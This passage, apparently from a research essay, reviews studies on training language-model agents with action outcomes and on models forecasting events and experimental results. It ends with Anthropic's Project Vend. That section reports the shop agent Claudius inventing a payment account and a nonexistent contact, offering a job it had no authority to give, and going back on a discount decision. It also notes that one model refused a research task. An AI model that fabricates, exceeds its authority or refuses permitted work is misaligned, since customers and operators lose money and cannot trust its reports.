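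In their own small study, editing a model's internal activity could make it use such information. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, six pairs of words to remember and asked for the partner of one of them. It answered correctly 32% of the time. Shifting its activity towards the answer that a probe had read from it raised accuracy to 75% and corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random shift of the same size corrected 21.

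Qwen3-4B's answers to the car-wash question fit the cup example because the model took the car into account but gave it too little weight. A model like that may need new facts about cars less than it needs practice in which the errand fails when the car stays at home.

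## Experiments that give models more experience of outcomes

If models mishandle unfamiliar situations because they lack experience, training them on the outcomes of actions should help, especially in situations that this training didn't cover. Several training experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this prediction, mostly with agents that use computers.

"More experience" can mean at least three things. The model may get more data about the kind of task it will be tested on. It may get feedback on its own actions, including its mistakes. Or it may have a body and feel the physical effects of what it does, such as a book catching on the one above it. The distinction matters because extra data could raise a model's scores even if Sutton is wrong that models have to learn consequences for themselves.

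### Trying the wrong button

Developers often train agents by imitation. For instance, an expert books flights on a website, and the model learns to produce the same clicks. Its training data includes no examples of what happens after a wrong click.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) supplied that information in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the model proposed alternative actions. The researchers carried out these actions and recorded the results, such as an error message after an invalid date, without scoring them.

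They used these records in two ways. In one, the model learned to predict outcomes by minimizing

L = −Σ log P(next state | state, action)

and then learned the expert's actions as usual. In the other, called self-reflection, the model compared the outcome of the expert's action with the outcome of its own alternative, and wrote an explanation of why the expert's was better. For example, a $30 red shirt breaks a shopper's $20 budget. The model then learned to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

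Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments, for each of three small models. Three of the environments also had tests outside the training domain. These are the success rates for the largest of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, except that the search row gives a score for the accuracy of the answers:

| Out-of-domain test | Imitation only | Predicting outcomes | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
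| Household tasks in a text simulation | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Answering questions by searching | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |
| Using software tools under changed conditions | 6.7% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

The added experience helped in all 18 out-of-domain comparisons across the three models. But the tasks in the last row are the closest to the car-wash question, because some of them lack a function or a piece of information that the agent needs. No model scored above 14% in that row with either method.

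The household result is more encouraging. After imitation alone, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17 points lower on the unfamiliar test cases than on the familiar ones, but the gap was only 8 points after it had also learned to predict outcomes. For the smallest model, however, the gap grew from 4 points to 6. The extra experience raised scores more reliably than it narrowed this gap.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on explanations written without access to outcomes lowered its success rate in a simulated online shop from 47.3% to 25.0%. Training it on explanations based on outcomes raised the rate from 47.3% to 58.2%, so the benefit didn't come simply from more written reasoning. A version trained only to prefer the expert's actions to the alternatives, also without outcomes, reached 53.1% before its training broke down, so learning this preference was enough for about half of the gain.

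The study is good evidence that outcomes help, but it doesn't show that the mistakes had to be the model's own, because none of the main comparisons gave a model the same number of outcomes from another agent's mistakes.

### The same records with different targets

An experiment can rule out the effect of extra data by giving every model the same records. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 sessions in which another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, typed commands into a computer terminal. About 45% of the tokens were the computer's output.

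In ordinary fine-tuning, a model reads this output but learns to predict only the agent's side of the session. The researchers trained some models this way and trained others to predict the output too. Then they gave both groups the same reinforcement learning.

Training the models only to imitate the agent made them worse at predicting the computer's output than they had been before fine-tuning. This complicates the argument about experience, because the usual way of turning a model into an agent can apparently make it lose some of what it learned from text about the results of actions.

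After reinforcement learning, the models trained on both sides of the session generally did better than their imitation-only counterparts. On 225 code-editing problems, a kind of task absent from the training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 13.9% at the first attempt, compared with 9.7% for its counterpart, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 14.2%, compared with 12.7%.

The results were less consistent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks. The larger model solved 11.0% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 12.3% for imitation alone. Given 16 attempts at each task, it solved 27.0% at least once, compared with 23.6% for imitation alone. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues attribute this to the model retaining a wider range of possible commands.

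It is also unclear how much the models gained from learning what particular commands do. When the researchers replaced the real output with output from other sessions, the larger model's first-attempt score fell from 7.9% to 3.7%, which suggests that the match between command and result matters. But when they substituted logs that were unrelated to the commands and easy to tell apart from real results, the score stayed at 7.9%. They report both controls only for models that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning, and the benefit of predicting output appeared only after that training.

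### Predicting the results of one's own commands

In both groups of that study, the model learned from another agent's sessions before acting for itself. In *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), models learned from their own commands during reinforcement learning. Every model received a reward of 1 if it completed a task and 0 if it didn't. Some also learned to predict how the computer would respond to each command, so even a failed attempt taught them about the effects of their commands.

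Training with reward alone raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 34.2% to 54.9% on new tasks of the kind it had trained on, but barely changed how well the model predicted the computer's responses. A model can evidently become much better at acting without becoming noticeably better at predicting what its actions will do.

Adding the prediction task raised the success rate to 63.7%. The model also became better at predicting the results of another model's commands, even on less familiar kinds of tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, adding the prediction task raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 2.7% to 5.2% and Qwen3-14B's from 5.2% to 10.8%. A third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%. These models are small, and even the best failed about nine in ten tasks.

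The comparison tests whether learning the details of what its actions did helps a model more than learning only whether it succeeded. It doesn't test the value of acting, because every model acted and received a reward.

In a follow-up, Shrivastava and colleagues removed the reward. Their best 8-billion-parameter model continued to act, but learned only by predicting what the computer would return. Its success rate rose by 10.0 and 5.2 points on two unfamiliar sets of tasks and fell by 3.9 points on a third. The researchers reported the best point in each run, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. They suspect that the method works when the feedback shows what to change, as a Python error message often does, and fails when the output gives little information about which command to try next.

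Computer output also includes many details that have nothing to do with the action. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) warns that training can be wasted on these details without teaching the model more about what actions do. Its method gives less weight to the tokens that are hardest to predict and ignores those the model already predicts confidently.

### Learning how software behaves

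Other developers have made predicting outcomes a large part of a model's training. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model called Code World Model to predict what programs do as well as their text. After each line of Python, the model predicts the values of the program's local variables. If the first line sets "cups" to 3 and the next adds 2, the model should predict that "cups" is now 5.

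The training data included more than 120 million Python functions with records of their execution, and 3 million sessions in which other models' agents worked on software. The team kept unsuccessful sessions because a failed repair still shows how the software responded. The finished model fixed 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, when it could generate several solutions and submit one. This score doesn't show how much the execution records contributed, because the model also had a great deal of other training. The records add relevant data but contain none of the model's own mistakes.

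Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, extended the approach to seven domains: terminals, software projects, web search, external tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. They had more than 10 million records of agents interacting with real systems. The model's task is to produce

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

where c describes the setting, the o's are the observations so far, and the a's are the actions, including the one just taken. The prediction ôₜ₊₁ should match what the real system returned.

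In one terminal example, the agent's command is "curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool". It asks a server on the same computer for data and passes the reply to a program that lays it out neatly. People normally type this when the server is running, so a model that relied on the usual pattern would predict neatly laid-out data. In this session, however, the computer lacked Node.js, the software that the server runs on. The model worked out the result as follows:

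1. Without Node.js, the server never started.
2. Nothing is therefore listening at port 3000, the address in the command, and the request fails.
3. The "-s" option suppresses the error message that would normally appear.
4. The layout program receives nothing.
5. It stops with an error, because an empty reply isn't valid data.

A running server is a hidden constraint here, much like the car's presence at the car wash. Zuo and colleagues chose the example to illustrate good reasoning, so it doesn't show how often the model gets such cases right.

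To test transfer, Zuo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model only on predicting terminal output. An AI judge scored its predictions against the real observations on a 100-point scale. The model's score rose from 52.0 to 63.5 for software projects and from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search. They take this as evidence that the model learned general facts about how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and terminal output can't have taught the model much about search engines that quickly. More likely, it learned to apply knowledge it already had, or to write predictions in a form the judge preferred.

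Prediction training also improved the model's actions. After training in which it took no actions, a 35-billion-parameter model scored higher on all seven agent benchmarks in the study. On the three that covered kinds of task absent from the training, its scores rose from 53.6 to 64.9, from 39.8 to 49.4 and from 62.3 to 71.3.

One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model kept changing the settings for where mail should go until it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before consulting those settings, so it added the address to the list of known recipients, which worked.

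The experiment compared the model with the same model before the extra training. It had no comparison group given equally long reinforcement learning on something else, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from predicting outcomes and how much from general practice at careful reasoning. Still, the model improved after learning from records of what other agents had done, which is fairly strong evidence that a model can get better at acting without making the relevant mistakes itself.

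### Practice in invented worlds

Models can also learn from simulated outcomes. Zuo and colleagues used their world model as a simulator to train another model to search for information in fictional worlds, including one with a made-up smartphone market in 2029. The simulator invented every search result. On a test that required searching the real web, the trained model's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3. Training the same original model with a live search engine instead raised its score to 45.6.

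The simulator had instructions to leave complete answers out of its search summaries, so the model had to learn to open the pages. Real summaries often contained enough information to answer the question, and the model trained on them opened fewer pages as training went on.

A similar experiment with software tools shows how much such obstacles can matter. Ordinary simulated practice lowered the score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5 and raised it on another from 21.5 to 24.6. When the simulator also introduced problems such as errors and incomplete results, the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8. These simulations also contained more information about each environment, so the obstacles may not explain the whole difference.

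These results fit the suggestion that Qwen3-4B may need practice with failed errands more than new facts about cars. They fit Sutton's account less well, because the model improved by practising on consequences that another language model had made up. But the simulator had learned from records of real systems, so the experiment doesn't show that text alone would have been enough.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

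Someone who had read many accounts of people dealing with wobbly stacks might learn to nudge each book gently and watch the cup before deciding which book to pull. They could use this method on a stack that nobody had described. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a neural network can learn such a strategy without acting during training.

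Their formal argument concerns a system of n variables, some of which affect others. An expert first sets each variable in turn and observes what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal:

do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then do(Xᵢ = x)

Here "do" means setting a variable directly instead of waiting for it to take that value. The experimenting stage is a fixed routine, so a learner can copy it in an unfamiliar system to get the information it needs. The learner then has to generalize only the step from experimental results to a good action, which it can learn from recorded examples.

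The researchers trained a network to imitate an expert in systems of five variables, A to E. In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly. They then let the network act in systems where D had the strongest influence on E, with the goal of making E as large as possible. The network experimented, found the new connection and came close to the best possible score. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E.

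In a version with ten variables, the network learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen those five together.

They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, either colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which property mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples, which used only two of the three properties. Chinchilla could solve games that depended on the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well for the first two properties, so an ordinary prompt might have worked less well.

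The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data can't reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a record of an experiment is still experimental data when someone else reads it. The record has to include what people did as well as what followed. For example, a video of cups falling off stacks of books would be much less useful if it didn't show who had pulled which book. Zhu similarly distinguishes models that learn what usually comes next from models that learn how an environment responds to an action.

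The learner must also be able to act after training. The researchers' network failed when it could only watch, but it could get the experience it needed in the new situation instead of during training. This may help explain how a model can explore games that no text describes, although current models have also had a lot of reinforcement learning.

Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies than models that only learn passively. Their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the expert's demonstrations were nearly perfect. The internet contains plenty of experiments, but in many of them people changed several things at once and credited the wrong one for the result.

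### What a body adds

None of these studies gave a model a body. Comparisons with people are more relevant to bodily experience, but they are hard to interpret because people and language models differ in so many ways.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, asked children aged three to seven, adults and language models to choose tools for unusual jobs, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. The models were nearly as good as people at saying which objects usually go together, but worse at choosing the object that would do the job.

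Children may have chosen better because they have handled many round objects. But they have also had years of feedback on their own actions and learn from far less text, so the study can't separate the effect of having a body from these other differences. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and much stronger models may now choose the teapot.

People who have been blind from birth provide a cleaner comparison, because they lack one kind of sensory experience but otherwise learn much as other people do. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. Their explanations were also similar, as were their judgements about unfamiliar objects. Blind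 people had evidently learned, largely through language, why things have the colours they do, even where they were less sure what those colours were.

This supports the view that language can teach a good deal about causes without the matching sensory experience. It doesn't show that language is enough for a system with no senses, since blind people can still touch, hear and move things.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,400 words by language models and people. The ratings covered properties such as how pleasant a thing is, how much people experience it by sight or smell, and which parts of the body they use to act on it. The models agreed with people most on properties unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory properties, and least on those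 related to movement. Models also trained on images came closer to human ratings on visual properties.

So text seems to convey less about how people move and handle things than about most other subjects. That gap is most likely to cause mistakes when the outcome of an action depends on force or friction.

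## Predicting the results of real experiments and events

Predicting who will win next year's election or how an unfinished experiment will turn out directly tests Sutton's claim that language models learn what people would say rather than what will happen, because no text yet contains the result. Researchers can wait for the outcome, or use one that appeared after the model's training data ended.

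A correct prediction doesn't show that the forecaster knows why things happen. Someone who knows only that three tugs in ten spill the coffee can forecast spills fairly well from that base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. But they couldn't tell from it how much a slower tug would help.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. For N yes-or-no questions it is

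Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI did solve one, so the forecast scored (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. If AI had failed, the forecast would have scored 0.0025. One bad score may be bad luck, so comparing forecasters fairly requires many questions.

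If an event's true probability is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Nobody can avoid the second part.

A forecaster can get a good score without knowing what causes the events. Suppose a central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged at nine out of ten meetings. Someone who gives "no change" a 90% chance every time will average a Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about the economy.

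### Models against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench regularly tests AI systems on questions about future events, so the answers can't be in their training data. It compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that the models would catch up in November 2026.

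AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

About half of the overall score comes from questions generated from databases, such as share prices, which suit machines because past data help a lot in answering them. The rest come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that models can copy the market price on these questions. When GPT-4.5 was given market forecasts, its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells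 superforecasters' work, but the objection is sound. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions too, though copied prices may have helped it.

Another weakness is that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and the newer models answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this by giving professionals and bots the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero means a tie. That difference could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in summer 2026, so the best human forecasters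 may retain a small advantage.

So current systems forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't predict what will happen, although the successful systems are usually language models combined with search tools and other software.

### What will happen and what an action will change

Alexander gives a political example of why event forecasts aren't enough. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may be yes even if a Democratic victory does no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president helps the Democrats win and may last into 2027. A forecaster can answer with

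P(bad economy in 2027 | Democrats win)

but someone deciding how to vote needs

P(bad economy in 2027 | do(Democrats win))

where "do" again means bringing something about instead of merely observing it.

ForecastBench mostly tests predictions of events as they unfold. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought models were still worse than superforecasters on these questions. The researchers are now also using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study causal questions, since they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

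In a randomized experiment on people, chance alone determines who gets a treatment, so a difference between the groups shows what the treatment changed, give or take sampling error. Predicting that difference is much closer to predicting the consequences of an action.

### Neuroscience abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) presents BrainBench, an early test of whether models can predict experimental results. It uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result, such as an increase instead of a decrease. Language models and human experts then had to pick the original. The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and the 171 experts averaged 63.4%.

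The researchers calculated the model's perplexity for each version, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's answer. The models didn't state or explain their choices.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the test abstracts had leaked into the models' training data. A model that has memorized a text, such as the Gettysburg Address, predicts it much better than one would expect from how well ordinary software compresses it. The abstracts didn't show this pattern. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier papers had more time to get into training data. A small model that the team trained on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, also beat the experts.

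Even so, BrainBench is weak evidence about predicting consequences. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call it easy because even a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scores above 80%. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excel at it. Such a model reads the result before the method, so it can't be predicting the result from the method. It probably detects whether the parts of an abstract fit together. Luo's models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, without the rest of the abstract. Detecting whether the parts fit takes information about neuroscience, but it's easier than stating a result in advance.

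The scientists also knew their results when they wrote the background, so the wording may contain hints. Publication bias could help too, because if journals prefer results that fit existing theories, the more expected version will often be the right one. Some neuroscience studies alter genes or give drugs while others only observe the brain, and BrainBench's overall score doesn't separate them.

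### Experiments on people

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is a better test of predictions about interventions. It covers 70 survey experiments in the United States, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how representative Americans would respond to the material in each condition, and the difference in simulated responses between conditions was the predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters.

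The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage can't explain it. Publication bias is also less of a worry than in BrainBench, because the experimenters registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results they hoped for.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects were. The economist Bickley, commenting on the version later published in *Nature*, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages really shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Someone could use these predictions to choose the most effective message, but not to decide whether sending it is worth the money.

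A more serious objection is that people already predict each other well and write about it constantly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, and the combined forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87. GPT-3.5's correlated at only 0.07, so the results weren't easy for every language model to predict. But GPT-4 may only have learned what a sensible person would expect, and Sutton's account allows for that kind of success.

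Experiments outside surveys may be harder to predict. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with weaker performance on complex social issues.

### Which idea will work better?

Intuition is much less helpful in AI research, where plausible ideas often fail. Wen's team collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method had appeared after the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1. The system could search only for related papers from before the cutoff.

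GPT-4.1 alone got 51.9% right, and stronger models with the same search tool did little better. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, the system got 77%. So the model's general training didn't enable it to make these predictions well, but it could learn how from records of other people's results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past comparisons match or beat frontier models.

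Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 experts on 45 harder pairs about language processing, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the advantage is quite uncertain. Still, the system can't have done this well by reproducing the experts' consensus, which was no more accurate than chance.

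The system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won, so it wasn't always choosing the newer idea. A model could score well that way because of publication bias, since researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones. The system did rely on some other cues, such as how specialized an idea was. It was right 80.6% of the time when the more specialized idea won, compared with 62.0% otherwise.

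The cleanest test used 33 comparisons from a study with unreleased ideas and results. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, test predictions of interventions most directly. They assembled 2,653 records of real experiments on AI systems. Each experiment started from a fixed recipe, changed something, and measured the gain or loss. The prediction has the form

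ĝ = M(E, a, H)

where E describes the original system, a is the change, H is a set of earlier results, and ĝ is the predicted gain. This is a world model in the sense used throughout, with an experiment as the action.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 either no earlier results or at most several hundred. They compared it with a simple program that finds the most similar past changes and predicts about the same result for the new one. The table shows how well each ranked new changes, where 1 is the correct order, 0 is no relation to the correct order and −1 is the reverse order.

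| What the predictor had to rank | Similarity program | Opus 5, no records | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| New changes to a system in the records (average of five) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Changes to a system absent from the records (average of five) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Changes to one such system, Nanochat | −0.17 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Predicting from similar changes worked when the system was familiar but failed badly on Nanochat. For example, one Nanochat experiment tested a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped other systems, so the program predicted an improvement of 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

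As in the minimal pairs, changing one fact reverses the right answer. The Muon case is a single example that the researchers picked, but the scores for Nanochat as a whole are also good evidence that the model wasn't only matching experiments by their surface similarities.

Experience still helped a great deal. In one of the environments, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its ranking score from 0.609 to 0.648. Giving it records of results while keeping reasoning effort at the lowest setting raised the score much further, to 0.892. As in the training experiments, the model could benefit from results that someone else had produced.

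Records from other systems improved the rankings more than the estimates of effect size. With these records, Opus 5's average error fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122. As in the survey experiments, the model was better at predicting which change would have the larger effect than at predicting how large the effect would be.

### Choosing the experiments

A researcher who can predict results doesn't need to run as many experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently models choose experiments. In each of eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, the model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the tested model decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

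Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

for reaching the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours for a result that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It did this on seven tasks, because it refused the eighth.

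The tasks are new and unpublished, so Opus 5.5 can't have remembered the solutions. But it didn't have to predict everything correctly, because it saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next. It could also spend any amount of time thinking within a five-day limit, because only the chip's working time counted.

A separate test in the same study measures only prediction. In 1,173 predictions, models read a description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in that attempt and their scores, and had to predict its score. Each error is a fraction of the typical change between earlier scores. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608, and random variation in training and scoring made an error below about 0.211 impossible. Recent models had closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

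Models can predict the effects of fairly specific interventions that no text describes, though with considerable error. No people made the same predictions, so it isn't clear whether Opus 5.5 outdid the experts because it predicted better or for some other reason. In one variation, the researchers made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early. Its efficiency rose by 38%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero.

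The experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The best of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The tasks also came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, this could be chance, and the experts hadn't faced the harder version.

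The interventions were not very unusual either. Of 540 final submissions by models, most adjusted or combined published techniques, and none had a major component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions. Good results on TasteVal therefore show that a model can judge how known methods will behave in a new setting, but not that it can predict what an entirely new method will do.

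### Training on predicted results

If a model predicts the results of experiments well enough, developers can use its predictions in place of some experiments. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose improvements to other language models. Reinforcement learning would have required testing about 25,600 proposals, which they estimate would have cost more than $16 million. Instead, a second language model read 100 real experimental records and predicted how much each proposal would help, and the first model received a reward based on that prediction.

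The researchers then ran the trained model's proposals on tasks it hadn't seen. For ordinary language models, its proposals produced an average gain of 17.1 on the researchers' scale, compared with a gain of 6.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and a loss of 7.9 for the same model before training. But the trained model beat GPT-6 Sol in only 57% of direct comparisons, and 39% of its proposals made things worse.

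Predicted results were useful only while the researchers kept checking them. Training pushes a model towards whatever the predictor rates highly, including proposals it overrates, and these soon differ from anything in the original records. When Lin and colleagues left the records fixed, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. They therefore paused training at intervals, actually ran some of the highest-rated proposals, and added the results to the predictor's input text. With these results, its rankings remained nearly as good as at the start, although its parameters did not change.

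## Agents whose mistakes have real costs

An agent that runs a shop or maintains a company's database can lose real money or records, and several have. Such mistakes show how models behave in ordinary work rather than on tests, but they are hard to interpret because the same mistake can have different causes.

Suppose a household robot pulls the bottom book from a stack and spills the coffee on top. It may not have foreseen the spill. It may have foreseen the spill but failed to act on the prediction, which is the belief-action gap that Okcu and colleagues tried to measure in a grid world. It may have lacked a fact, for example because the cup was out of view. Or its owner may have given it too much access by letting it handle a stack it had no need to touch. Too much access can combine with any of the other three causes, because access determines how much damage a mistake does.

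### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

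Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic, an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, other orders followed, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. Its worst loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

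Claudius lacked a fact about the cubes that it could have looked up, but the discounts are harder to explain that way. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one employee pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It had understood the objection well enough to make a plan, so it probably failed to use what it knew. It may also have lost track of the decision, since it relied on notes for anything that no longer fit in its context.

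At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In making that promise, it failed to predict what its own actions could achieve. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the business expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also got new instructions and better tools for tracking customers, checking suppliers' prices in a browser and collecting payment before ordering. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item.

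Anthropic kept changing the setup, so it is unclear from the results how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Several gains have explanations other than a better model. Claudius had sold cubes at a loss without knowing what they cost, but later it could see its costs. Andon Labs also bought a laser to engrave cubes in-house, which made it easier to profit on some of them. And employees had grown tired of asking for discounts.

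Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple rule that Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. The old model, Sonnet 3.7, could already search the web, so a similar rule might have prevented some of the early losses, but nobody tested that model with the new procedure.

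Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic set up a second agent, Seymour Cash, to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item rather than part of it, as a discount does. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

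Unusual requests still caused trouble. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The law is public, so the models might have recalled it if anyone had asked whether the deal was legal. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was well below California's minimum.

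No person ran the same shop for comparison. A human shopkeeper would probably have noticed that the discounts made no sense, but might also have struggled with customers who treated tricking the shop as a game. Ordinary customers would be a fairer test. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project has grown into AI-run stores and cafes, which may soon provide more evidence of that kind.

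### The simulated version

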